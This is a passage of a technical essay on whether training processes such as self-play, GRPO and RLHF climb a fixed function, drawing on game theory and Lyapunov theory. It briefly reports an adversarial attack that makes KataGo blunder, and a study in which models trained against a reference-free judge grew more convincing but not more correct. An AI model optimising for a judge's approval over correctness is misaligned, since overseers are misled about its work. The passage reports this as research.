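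They turned to experiments for that. They sampled about 1,000 players per game, using standard search programs at many depths and with different random seeds, and added some programs that tried to lose. For StarCraft II, they used agents from an existing learning system. They sorted the players into clusters by finding the Nash mixture, setting its members aside as a cluster, and repeating this on the rest. In all nine real games, the clusters were largest at middling strength. Blotto, which few people play for fun, didn't have this shape. Its clusters instead kept growing as strength increased.

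The samples cover only a tiny fraction of the games' possible strategies. Noughts and crosses alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ distinct strategies, and Go was played on a 3-by-3 board. The search programs were also chosen for convenience and may cluster differently from trained networks.

In a second experiment, Czarnecki and colleagues tested how large a population has to be to reach the best player. They started with the k weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest available player that beat the current population on average. Small populations cycled in every real game. Larger ones improved but then cycled among stronger players, and those above a critical size reached the best player in almost every case. A single player was enough under pure Elo ratings, and no population size was enough in the disc game.

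In a simple case, players fall into layers, where everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one and all cycles lie within layers. A newcomer that beats every member of a layer must then come from a higher one. Beating a group too small to include the whole layer doesn't guarantee this.

Self-play is a group of one, so from this experiment it seems that AlphaZero should have circled. But the experiment, by design, used the weakest winner at each step. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that search, a good network design or imitation of human games starts a system at a high level of skill, where there are fewer cycles. AlphaZero searched ahead before each move, which fits this explanation. If they are right, its self-play succeeded because of the structure of chess and Go and the strength of its search, in line with Byrnes's remark about the lack of a guarantee.

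### AlphaStar and the beaten Go programs

StarCraft II was harder for self-play because players build armies without seeing most of what the opponent is doing, and many armies have a natural counter. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top human ranks in 2019, therefore trained in a league. Its main agents played against themselves and their predecessors, while other agents, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Czarnecki and colleagues describe the exploiters as an explicit attempt to cover the game's cycles.

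Oriol Vinyals and colleagues, who developed AlphaStar, also tried training it without parts of this system. Plain self-play produced a highly rated agent, but it was more forgetful, doing worse against some of its own past versions. Rating alone would therefore have understated the need for the league. *A-PSRO* (2023), a later paper on learning in games of this kind, likewise warns that methods which follow the slope of the payoff often stagnate in a game's cyclic part.

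In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published an attack on KataGo, a program trained largely by self-play to play Go, which had seemed to be the safer case. They trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, by leading it into serious blunders, but human amateurs beat the attacker easily.

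The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs and amateurs beat the attacker, so one of the strongest Go players in the world is part of a cycle. If Go had perfect layers, all three would have to share one, which would put a superhuman program no higher than the amateurs it beats. The looser form of the spinning top is consistent with this result, since it requires only that a whole cluster do at least as well as a lower one when each chooses its best mixture. But the case shows that narrowness near the top, measured on a sample of ordinary players, is poor evidence that no weak player can beat a strong one. Balduzzi and colleagues made the general point in 2019 that it is always possible that a player who seems dominated belongs to a cycle nobody has seen in full.

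Training raised KataGo's rating against the opponents it met to a superhuman level but left it far from equilibrium. The claim that self-play "makes the system better at Go" can therefore refer to either its rating against those opponents or its distance from equilibrium.

### Self-play for language models

Earlier self-play programs played games such as chess and StarCraft, but much current work applies self-play to language models. *SPADE* (2026) traces self-play from TD-Gammon through AlphaStar to several recent designs. In SPIN (2024), a model learns to distinguish its own outputs from human demonstrations. In Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024), the model judges its own answers and trains on the judgements. In Self-Questioning Language Models (2025), the model sets itself problems on a given topic and earns a reward for problems that it solves only some of the time.

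These designs differ in how much changes during training. *Search Self-play* (2025) observes that some earlier methods train only the solver and not the problem-setter, so the two can't evolve together. In its own method the setter learns too, and a search of outside sources checks that each problem has a correct answer. The standard for a correct answer therefore stays fixed while the choice of problems changes. In the self-questioning model, the setter no longer earns reward for a problem once the model has mastered it, so the setter's target changes by design.

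*Breaking the Impasse* (2026) uses the setup closest to that of the board games. One model plays both sides of a social game, with an instruction that assigns its role, so its opponent gets stronger as it improves. Since moving first can be an advantage, the training compares each result with the average for that role. This removes a bias from the updates, but each result is still measured against an opponent that keeps changing.

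*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) has one model act as both challenger and solver. It adds the two losses, with a coefficient on the challenger's, and takes a gradient step on the sum. If each loss depends on data that the current model generates, the sum isn't one fixed function, even though the update resembles single-loss training. In the disc game, for example, if the same weights play both sides and the two losses are exact opposites, the losses sum to zero at every state. Yet each side's update treats the other side as fixed, and the weights move in a circle.

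For SPIN and similar methods, a more promising candidate is distance from the human demonstrations, which is well defined throughout training because the demonstrations don't change. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) connects these methods with adversarial imitation learning, in which a learner tries to produce behaviour that a critic can't distinguish from an expert's. But a GAN has the same setup, and its weights circled the target even though the target was well defined. The paper also warns that existing versions of these methods can destabilise training.

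When a model serves as judge, training may increase the judge's approval and nothing else. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained models of 1.7 to 14 billion weights on school mathematics problems, using a judge that had no reference answers, and then audited them on 1,319 separate problems. The models became more convincing to the judge but not more correct, so the judge's score was a well-defined scalar function but the wrong one to increase.

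None of this settles whether language models cycle during self-play. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) provides one tool for finding out. It applies the split into ratings and cycles to preferences between outputs, and proves that the split is unique once the pool is fixed. An engineer could save every version of a model, play them all against one another and look for late versions that lose to early ones. A rising score on a fixed benchmark can't replace this test, because a model might improve at mathematics while its strategies in a negotiation game cycle. The runs would also have to be long enough to reveal a cycle. Even rock-paper-scissors needs three moves to return to the start, and the runs in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* mostly lasted two iterations and sometimes five.

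## Reinforcement learning and training on human preferences

In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. If each action always earns the same reward, this looks like single-loss training with the sign reversed. But in self-play, the reward depends on an opponent that keeps changing.

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is an answer. Let π(a) be the probability of action a, which depends on the network's weights, and let R(a) be its reward. The expected reward is J = Σπ(a)R(a), with gradient ΣR(a)∇π(a). Because ∇π(a) = π(a)∇log π(a), this gradient is also the average of

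R(a)∇log π(a)

over actions drawn from the policy. A program can therefore estimate the gradient by trying actions and recording the rewards. Ronald Williams published this method, called REINFORCE, in 1992, and Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, rederive it for language models.

The program never has to calculate J. In his exchange with Fowler, Byrnes half-remembered this formula and offered it, along with the line of code for 1/√x, as an example of a process that improves a quantity it doesn't compute.

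If R is fixed and the updates are exact and continuous, −J is a potential function. The policy determines which actions the program tries, but J already includes this effect. Finite steps and sampling noise weaken the result just as they do in single-loss training.

### A missing discount factor

Many tasks take several steps, and engineers often *discount* later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps after the start by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. The gradient of the expected discounted reward is then the average of a sum over steps. The term for step t is γᵗ times ∇log π for the action taken, times the discounted reward expected from that step onwards. Most programs discount the rewards inside each term but leave out the γᵗ in front.

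Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, asked whether the shortened update is the gradient of some other function. In their counterexample, an agent first chooses whether to continue or stop. If it continues, it chooses between a reward of 1 and nothing. Let p₁ = σ(θ₁) be the probability that it continues and p₂ = σ(θ₂) the probability that it then takes the reward, where σ is the S-shaped curve from Elo's model. The shortened update is

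dθ₁/dt = γσ′(θ₁)p₂ and dθ₂/dt = p₁σ′(θ₂).

The slope of the update's first component in θ₂ is γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), and the slope of its second component in θ₁ is σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). If γ is below 1, these slopes differ everywhere, so the update fails the symmetry test and isn't the gradient of any function, even over a small region.

The agent still improves, because the update never lowers either probability and always raises p₁p₂, the chance of getting the reward. For γ above 0, the asymmetry disappears if we measure θ₁ in units √γ times as large, because the update is then steepest ascent on p₁p₂. The counterexample settles the question Nota and Thomas asked, but it doesn't show that the update lacks a direction.

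Their other example is more damaging. The agent has only one weight, so it chooses action 1 with the same probability p in every situation. At the first step, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns −1. At the second, action 1 earns −2 but leads to a reward of 100, while action 2 earns 2 but leads to −100. Always choosing action 1 gives 99 in total, and always choosing action 2 gives −99.

Nota and Thomas set γ = 0, so that only the immediate reward counts. If p is the probability of choosing action 1, the first step contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update and the second contributes −4p(1 − p). The total is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so the agent ends up always choosing action 2. This is the worst policy by both total reward and discounted reward, which here is the first reward alone. The correct gradient would have multiplied the second contribution by γ = 0 and sent p to 1.

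This agent has a single weight, so its update must have a potential function, which is 2p. The update that has a potential function under the original units therefore leads to the worst policy, and the update without one leads to the best.

Nota and Thomas reviewed eight popular algorithms and found that all of them left out the factor. Only one of the papers mentioned it. In a 2026 revision, they caution that their theorem doesn't cover complete algorithms such as PPO, which improves a fixed function of each batch of data before collecting the next. They also say that methods without the factor work well in practice, for reasons nobody has fully explained. The factor makes no difference when a language model gets one reward for a whole answer, because there is only one step.

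### Learning from one's own predictions

Many algorithms also learn to predict the discounted reward that will follow from each situation, called its value. *Temporal-difference learning* adjusts the prediction for one situation towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discount factor γ times the prediction for the next situation. The update treats the target as fixed, although it depends on the same weights as the prediction being adjusted. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this update looks like stochastic gradient descent but isn't a gradient update on any objective.

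This kind of training can diverge even with a single weight. Suppose a program predicts w for one situation and 2w for the next, and there are no rewards, so both true values are zero. If it trains only on the move from the first situation to the second, its target for the first prediction is 2γw. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, so after 100 updates w is about 2,200 times its initial value. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) plots the same kind of divergence in a larger counterexample by Leemon Baird.

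Freezing the target for a while doesn't help here. With the target frozen at 1.8w, training is ordinary regression, and the squared error falls to zero. But w is then 1.8 times as large, and so is the next target. After ten rounds w has grown 357-fold, even though each round minimized its own loss.

Temporal-difference learning can also converge when its update isn't the gradient of any function. Suppose a policy moves through three situations in a ring, and the program has a separate weight for each prediction. The second prediction affects the update of the first by a factor of γ, but the first doesn't affect the update of the second, so the Jacobian is asymmetric. With γ = 0.9, its eigenvalues are −0.1 and −1.45 ± 0.78i, up to a common factor, so the predictions spiral toward the true values, as in the first section's example.

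Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, explain why this works. They assume the predictions are linear in the weights and that training visits each situation as often as the policy does. The symmetric part of the update's Jacobian is then the Jacobian of gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function, and the antisymmetric part only moves the weights sideways. The squared distance from the final weights is therefore a strict Lyapunov function. The sideways part vanishes if the policy makes every move as often as its reverse, which is the case named in the title of *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* (2018). The program with predictions w and 2w breaks the assumption about visits, because it never trains on what follows the second situation.

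Neural networks aren't linear in their weights. Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, prove convergence for very wide two-layer networks with added noise and a penalty on large weights. The proof requires the weights to approach the best fit to the current target faster than the target moves away. The noise and the penalty help meet this condition, but they also shift the final predictions away from the true values.

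### What GRPO climbs

Many engineers now use *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) to train language models on problems with checkable answers, and *SmartThinker* (2026) describes it as widely used for reasoning models. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward, often 1 if correct and 0 if not. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result in place of R(a).

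*GradAlign* (2026) shows that subtracting the group's mean reward shrinks the expected update slightly but doesn't change its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes the function that the model climbs. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the standard deviation in a large group is about √(p(1 − p)). Davis and Recht observe that 1/√(p(1 − p)) is the slope of 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO approximately climbs the average of 2 arcsin √p over the questions. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) arrives at the same function.

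This difference can matter only when there is more than one question, since arcsin √p rises whenever p does. Suppose the model's success rate rises from 1 to 6 per cent on a hard question but falls from 50 to 40 per cent on an easier one. The sum of 2 arcsin √p rises by about 0.09, but average accuracy falls from 25.5 to 23 per cent. The change is therefore an improvement under GRPO's objective and a loss under REINFORCE's. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer either function in general. A model that answered every question perfectly would maximise both.

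*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) gives the exact function that GRPO climbs, for groups of any size, when rewards are 0 or 1. In groups of 64, a small gain in p, the probability of a correct answer, counts about 2 to 8 times as much as it would under REINFORCE, depending on p. In groups of two, a small gain counts the same at every p, so GRPO climbs average accuracy.

Engineers often add a penalty on the model's relative entropy from a reference model, usually the model before this training. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) warns against putting this penalty into the reward before dividing by the standard deviation, because the division is part of the objective. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses the case where the model solves the penalised problem completely in each round, using the standard deviation from the previous round. If the reference model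 succeeds 10 per cent of the time and the penalty has a weight of 1, the success rate rises to 76 per cent, then falls to 53 and settles at 45. In practice the weight is often much smaller, and the reward then dominates.

Rewards with more than two levels cause a further problem. *GradAlign* considers three equally likely answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, sampled in groups of two. The gradient of expected reward changes the scores that determine the answers' probabilities in the proportions −4, −1 and 5. GRPO changes them in the proportions −2, 0 and 2, because only the order of the two rewards matters after the division.

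*GradAlign* doesn't address whether GRPO then climbs some other function, but the symmetry test can settle this. At the equal mix, the derivative of the first score's update with respect to the second score is 1/27, while the derivative of the second score's update with respect to the first is 3/27. These differ, so no potential function exists, at least in these coordinates. The policy still can't cycle, because the best answer's score always gains on the worst one's.

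### Three judges and one score

For many tasks, such as writing a polite letter, there is no automatic way to check the answer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and an engineer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The usual *Bradley-Terry* model gives each answer a score r and predicts that people prefer y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), as in Elo's model of chess. The engineer then trains the language model to raise its expected score minus a penalty for diverging from the reference model.

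If the engineer freezes the reward model, the expected score minus the penalty is a fixed function of the language model's weights, but that function may not represent the judges' preferences. Suppose three judges rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each judge is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a *Condorcet cycle*.

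The Bradley-Terry model predicts a two-to-one preference when two scores differ by log 2, or about 0.69. If judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one, A would have to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible. If the judges compare every pair equally often, the best fit is three equal scores, which predict an even split for every pair. Only the penalty for departing from the reference model then affects training, so the language model stays at the reference model.

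In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can match the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no such cycle. More elaborate reward models have the same limit. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* notes that models with several kinds of score still combine them into one number before comparing answers. Models that compare answers in pairs can represent cycles, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers.

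### When the reward changes with the policy

Engineers can also retrain the reward model as the language model changes. Suppose the language model almost always gives answer A, with an occasional B or C, and the judges compare only answers it has produced. Nearly all the comparisons then involve A. A beats B and loses to C, so the new reward model scores C about 0.69 above A and B about 0.69 below it. The rare comparisons between B and C hardly affect the fit. The language model trains on these scores until it almost always gives C. In the next round B gets the highest score, and in the round after that A does.

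The model is then back where it began, although the judges' preferences never changed. In each round it increased the value of a function that was fixed for that round, just as the program with frozen targets lowered its loss in each of its rounds.

Fowler proposed an example, which he called contrived, of how training on human feedback could fail to be conservative. In it, the judges' preferences change with what they have just read. After dense scientific jargon they prefer light prose, and after light prose they prefer something more formal.

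Whether this training loops depends on how long each reward model stays in use. If the language model trains on each one until it writes in only one style, it alternates between jargon and light prose, and two rounds bring it back to the start. Now suppose that the readers' preferences follow every small change. Let x be the share of jargon, and let the advantage of jargon be 1 − 2x. Then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x),

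which has the same form as the Hawk-Dove game. The model settles at an even mixture of the styles. Because x is a single number, a potential function exists even though the readers' preferences depend on what they have read.

Fowler also remarked that training on human feedback, like evolution, has no internal representation of what it optimises. A reward model provides an explicit representation, but these examples show that training can still cycle if the engineer keeps replacing the reward model.

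A reward that depends on the policy can have a potential function even when there are many possible answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studies training in which an answer earns more if the model's other attempts agree with it. If pᵢ is the probability of answer i, the average update to its score is proportional to pᵢ(pᵢ − Σpⱼ²). This is the gradient of ½Σpⱼ², half the probability that two attempts agree. The function exists because two matching answers benefit each other equally, as two alleles in the same body do. The function doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a model that gives a wrong answer 60 per cent of the time and the right one 40 per cent will converge on the wrong one.

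### Seeking an equilibrium instead of a maximum

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, does not use scores. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) describes it as a game between two policies, in which each tries to produce answers that people prefer to the other's. A penalty keeps both policies close to a reference model. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing alone. With the penalty, this equilibrium is unique.

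For the three judges, if the reference model gives each answer equally often, the equilibrium does too. This mixture is a reasonable response to the cycle, since no answer beats all the others. Liu and colleagues prove that, when the penalty is negligible, the solution mixes several answers if and only if no answer beats every other by a majority. RLHF with a negligible penalty tends to settle on a single answer whether or not such a winner exists.

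Training need not reach an equilibrium. Suppose the probability of each answer follows the replicator equation, with its chance of beating the current policy's answer as its fitness. Without the penalty, the three judges' preferences produce a zero-sum game of rock-paper-scissors, and the probabilities move in closed loops. With any positive penalty, the equilibrium's relative entropy from the current policy always falls, whatever the pairwise preferences, and in this example the loops become inward spirals. With a penalty weight of 0.04, one turn near the equilibrium takes about 65 units of time and removes 93 per cent of the distance to it. The penalty has much the same effect as mutation in rock-paper-scissors or a slope penalty in a GAN.

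| Training on the three judges' preferences | What the model does | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model, all pairs compared equally often | Stays at the reference model | Expected score minus penalty |
| Reward model retrained on the latest answers | Goes from A to C to B and back to A | A different one each round, none overall |
| Direct comparison, no penalty | Circles the equal mix | No strict one |
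| Direct comparison with a penalty | Spirals in to the equilibrium | Relative entropy from the equilibrium |

Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO with groups of two has the same payoff as Nash learning, apart from the penalty and some constants, because it depends only on which of the two answers is better. The comparisons are transitive if the rewards come from fixed scores, but may not be if the rewards come from a judge who looks at both answers together, in which case GRPO can inherit the judge's cycles.

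How much this matters depends on how often real preferences are cyclic. If three judges rank three answers at random, the probability of a Condorcet cycle is only 1 in 18. Liu and colleagues prove that this probability approaches 1 as the number of answers grows, even when some answers are systematically more popular than others. But their result comes from a model of how people rank answers, not from data about actual judges. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses real ratings of answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, but constructs the cycles by switching from one quality to another between comparisons. The resulting four sets of 216 to 363 examples are useful for testing whether a preference model can represent a cycle. Because the examples were selected for being cyclic, they can't be used to estimate how often a majority of people would prefer A to B, B to C and C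 to A.

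## Whether a goal requires a function to climb

No list of scores can represent the majority preferences of the three judges in the previous section. The same is true of a single person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A *utility function* gives preferred options higher numbers, so A's number would have to be higher than itself. Someone could also exploit her by charging a penny for each swap from A to C, C to B and B back to A, leaving her three pennies poorer with the option she started with.

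The best case for Fowler's requirement extends this reasoning from preferences to processes. Having a goal means ranking some states above others, and pursuing it means moving to higher-ranked states. If a process returned to its starting state after a series of such moves, that state would rank above itself, which is impossible, so a process that cycles has no goal.

This argument is valid, but it depends on three assumptions: that the goal ranks the states of the process, that the ranking stays the same, and that every change in pursuit of the goal is an improvement. Ordinary purposeful behaviour can violate any of them.

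### A thermostat, a patrol and a chase

Suppose a thermostat switches a heater on when the room cools to 19 degrees and off when it warms to 21. In steady weather, the state (the temperature and the position of the switch) repeats exactly, so no strict Lyapunov function exists. Yet a thermostat is a standard example of a goal-directed device. Even if its goal belongs to whoever set the dial, a person who feeds a stove by the same rule clearly has a goal, and the room still cycles.

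The assumption about constant improvement fails in this case, because no change makes the room better when it is between 19 and 21 degrees. But the distance between the temperature and that range never increases. In a room at 12 degrees, the distance starts at 7 degrees, falls to zero as the heater runs, and then stays at zero. It is a weak Lyapunov function that changes only while the temperature is outside the range. The example is therefore consistent with a more modest requirement, that a goal needs a function of this kind.

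A guard on patrol doesn't fit the original requirement either. Suppose she walks round four doors that are five minutes apart, and so checks each one every 20 minutes. Her position repeats on every round, and no ranking of positions could explain why she keeps walking, since a guard who stopped at the highest-ranked door would be neglecting the others. If we add the time since each door was last checked to the state, this larger state also repeats every 20 minutes.

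Again there is a function that falls and then stays level, though it isn't the most obvious one. If all four doors have gone unchecked for two hours when she reaches the first, the longest time any door has gone unchecked rises from 120 to 135 minutes before she reaches the last. But the number of doors unchecked for more than 20 minutes falls from four to zero on the first round and stays there.

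In a chase, the candidate function, here the gap between the animals, can rise for a long time. Suppose a hare runs round a circle of radius 100 metres at 5 metres per second, and a dog chases it at 3 metres per second, running straight towards it at every moment. The dog settles into a circle of radius 60 metres, staying 80 metres from the hare, and both animals' positions repeat about every 126 seconds. If the dog starts 10 metres behind the hare, the gap widens at almost 2 metres per second at first. The dog chases the hare throughout, even though the gap grows and then stays the same.

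The dog's running always reduces the gap by 3 metres per second, while the hare's running increases it by whatever part of the hare's speed points away from the dog. Price and Ewens divided the change in mean fitness into two parts in much the same way, and each network in a GAN lowers its own loss while the other network changes. The dog ranks places differently as the hare moves, so the assumption of a fixed ranking fails. Fowler accepted a similar possibility when he agreed that training like AlphaZero's could loop on some other game and still be optimisation.

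### Ranking histories, or only some of the variables

The guard's goal seems to rank whole nights rather than positions, and the same is true of many goals. Suppose a robot earns a point for each parcel it carries from a shelf to a loading bay. If we rank its possible working days by points, it spends the best day going back and forth. We use this ranking to compare what the robot does with what it could have done instead, whereas we use a Lyapunov function to compare a system's state at each moment with its earlier states.

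This difference weakens the analogy with cyclic preferences. Someone who travels to the office every morning and home every evening prefers days that contain both, and a utility function over days can represent this. Unlike the person who pays pennies to go from A to C to B and back to A, she doesn't prefer the office to home and also home to the office.

However, allowing functions of histories doesn't save the requirement that a goal needs a function to climb. The length of a history always increases, even for a rock, so every process would meet the requirement. The number of parcels the robot has delivered is a more relevant function of its history, but it isn't part of the state because it doesn't affect what the robot does next. If functions of histories count, a cycle of states no longer shows that a process lacks a goal.

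Another reply is that a goal ranks states by only a few variables, such as the temperature of the room. This doesn't help with an exact cycle, because when the full state returns, those variables return to their earlier values, and so does every function of them.

The choice of variables matters for real cycles, which are rarely exact. An oil heater uses some oil on every cycle, so the full state of the house never repeats before the tank runs dry. The oil level keeps falling, although emptying the tank is not the thermostat's purpose. Fowler's Lazy River also uses up energy, since its fans need electricity to keep the water moving. If the state has to include everything, almost any real process passes the test of having a function to climb, because it uses something up. If we may choose the variables, the result depends on which ones we choose. Temperature is a good choice for the thermostat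 because the switch responds to temperature and not to the oil level.

### Things that merely settle

A potential function is not sufficient for a goal. Hot coffee and a ball settling in a bowl with heavy friction both have potential functions, but neither has a goal in any ordinary sense. Coffee loses heat at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature and the room's. If the room is at 20 degrees and the coffee cools at 5 per cent of the difference per minute, its temperature T obeys dT/dt = −0.05(T − 20), so 0.025(T − 20)² is a potential function.

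If the room cools to 10 degrees, the coffee cools to 10 degrees too. If the weather outside turns colder, the thermostat runs the heater for longer and the room stays between 19 and 21 degrees, provided the heater is strong enough. So the thermostat holds its end result steady when circumstances change, although it has no strict Lyapunov function, while the coffee's end result changes even though the coffee has a potential function.

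William James made a related comparison in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). If a card covers a magnet, iron filings press against the card and stay there. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, finds a way round it or climbs over it. The filings only get closer to the magnet, but Romeo's way round may at first increase his distance from Juliet. We could still describe his progress as steady by measuring the length of the shortest open route instead of the direct distance, but to define that function we would have to know where the walls and gates are.

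Selection among rocks on a beach is a harder case. Suppose the waves wear away hard rocks at 1 per cent a year and soft rocks at 5 per cent. If the two kinds start out equally common, 88 per cent of the surviving rocks are hard after 50 years. The shares obey the replicator equation with a fixed negative fitness for each kind, so mean fitness rises throughout. Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, considers whether the hardness of the rocks has the function of resisting erosion. Justin Garson, a philosopher who extended the idea of function to things that persist without reproducing, argues that it doesn't, because the rocks don't affect one another's survival enough to form a population.

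Bourrat finds this argument inadequate and accepts that the rocks have a function, but an uninteresting one. Reproduction allows a useful variation to spread and later variations to build on it, which can produce complex organs such as eyes. Rocks only disappear at different rates. Mean fitness rises in the same way in both cases, so its rise can't be what makes selection among organisms more interesting than erosion.

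There is also a general reason to expect that having such a function is not sufficient for having a goal. An equilibrium is *asymptotically stable* if the process stays near it after a small disturbance and eventually returns to it. As *Strict Lyapunov functions and energy decay in Hamiltonian chains with degenerate damping* (2024) recounts, Lyapunov showed that an equilibrium with a strict Lyapunov function is asymptotically stable, and a converse theorem shows that every asymptotically stable equilibrium has such a function. The existence of a strict Lyapunov function therefore shows only that the process settles at that equilibrium.

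### A function for every process

Charles Conley's theorem, published in 1978, also covers processes that never settle. It uses a looser definition of returning to the start, which Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) illustrate in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*. Alice simulates a process on a computer that makes a small rounding error at every step, and a demon called Bob chooses the errors. If Bob can always return the simulation to its starting state, however precise the computer is, that state is *chain recurrent*. Every rest point and every state on a cycle is chain recurrent, because the process returns to it even without errors.

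*The fundamental theorem of dynamical systems* (Norton, 1995) defines the function that Conley's theorem supplies, called a *complete Lyapunov function*. It is continuous and falls along every path outside the chain recurrent set. Within that set, it is constant on each recurrent part and has a different value on each one. A part is a group of states between which Bob can move Alice in both directions. *On Conley's Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems* (Razvan, 2000) states the theorem in one sentence, which says that every continuous flow on a compact metric space has a function that strictly decreases along every path outside the chain recurrent set. The triangle of population shares is compact because it is bounded and includes its edges.

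The theorem doesn't conflict with the earlier result that a cycle rules out a strict Lyapunov function, because the complete function can stay constant on the cycle. The theorem is less informative when more of the space is recurrent. Papadimitriou and Piliouras show that under the replicator equation, only the rest points are recurrent in a potential game. In a zero-sum game with an equilibrium that contains every type, such as the balanced version of rock-paper-scissors, every state is recurrent. The complete function is therefore constant, like the useless function from the first section that equals 5 at every state.

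Many processes lie between these extremes. Suppose we add a fourth type, a dud that loses one point to each of rock, paper and scissors. If w is the dud's share, then dw/dt = −w(1 − w), so a share of 50 per cent drops to under 5 per cent in three units of time, while the other three types keep circling. The dud's share is a complete Lyapunov function because it falls whenever the dud is present alongside other types and stays at zero when only the other three are circling.

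This is a simple case of a theorem that Biggar and Shames (2023) prove in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games*. Every zero-sum game has one region that attracts all the mixed states, and that region depends only on which choices beat which, not on the margins. In one of their examples, raising a payoff from 3 to 4 moves the equilibrium to a different set of choices but leaves the region unchanged.

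A complete Lyapunov function can also fail to reflect a direction that exists. Papadimitriou and Piliouras describe an example of Conley's in which every point inside a square moves straight down and every point on the boundary stands still. Height is a strict Lyapunov function, because it falls whenever a point moves. But arbitrarily small nudges can carry a point along the boundary from the bottom to the top, so every state is chain recurrent and the complete function is constant.

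Conley's theorem has been summarized in two opposite ways. According to *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), it states that all such systems eventually cycle, if one redefines cycling. Papadimitriou and Piliouras say informally that every game behaves like a potential game once one takes the recurrent sets as its outcome. If having a function to descend showed that a system had a goal, the theorem would show both that all such systems have goals and that they all eventually cycle.

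To build a complete Lyapunov function, mathematicians first find every attractor, a set that draws in the paths around it, and its *repeller*, which contains all the states the attractor doesn't draw in. For each pair they choose a function that is lowest on the attractor and highest on the repeller, and then they combine these functions. The result records where the paths go, which they had to know before they could build it. Hafstein and Suhr show in *Smooth Complete Lyapunov Functions for ODEs* that the function can be smooth, and *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative* (2021) shows that one can choose in advance how fast it falls. That freedom is useful for computing such functions, but it makes it less likely that a process's own goal can be found among them.

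### Making any descent the steepest

A potential function is a stricter requirement for anyone who thinks Lyapunov functions are too easy to find, but only slightly stricter if they can choose how to measure distance. The process must descend a potential function by the steepest route, which is what Fowler means by "conservative", and the steepest route depends on how distance is measured.

In *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012) prove that if a flow has a strict Lyapunov function, then some measure of distance makes the flow the steepest descent on that function everywhere except at rest points.

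For example, the spiral from the first section, (−x−y, x−y), lowers V = ½(x² + y²). At (1, 0), the spiral step is (−1, 1) and the direct step towards the origin is (−1, 0). Both lower V at a rate of 1. By the ordinary measure, the spiral step is √2 long and the direct step is 1 long, so the direct step is steeper, meaning that it lowers V more per unit of length. If we instead define the squared length of a step (p, q) from this point as 2p² + 2pq + q², the spiral step is 1 long and the direct step is √2 long. The spiral step is then the steepest of all possible steps. At every other point, we use the same formula, rotated by that point's angle around the origin.

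This measure cannot be extended to the origin. A unit step in the x direction has a squared length of 2 at every other point on the x axis and 1 at every other point on the y axis, however close to the origin, so no value at the origin fits both. The earlier finding that no measure makes the spiral a gradient system still holds, because it applied to the whole plane, including the rest point. Bílý (2014), in *Transformace ODR na gradientové systémy ve stacionárních bodech*, looks for conditions under which such a measure does extend to an isolated rest point.

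The measure of distance isn't unique either. *On Lyapunov functions and gradient flow structures in linear consensus systems* (2014) finds several measures that fit the same dynamics and the same function. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, explain why this is a problem for neuroscience, where many theories describe learning as gradient descent on some cost function. With n quantities to adjust, the measure consists of n(n + 1)/2 functions, which is 3 for two synapses and 500,500 for a thousand. Unless something limits the choice of measure, saying that the brain follows the steepest path predicts very little about which path it takes.

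Surace and colleagues recommend first choosing how to measure the size of a change, on independent grounds, and then checking whether the process is a gradient. For example, two changes might count as equally large if they use the same amount of the organism's energy. They add that a measure's special status in statistics doesn't show that natural selection would favour it. This weakens the case for Shahshahani's geometry, which relied partly on its use in statistics. A better reason for using it is that selection multiplies what is already there, so a type's share changes in proportion to the share itself.

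### Reading the function off the mechanism

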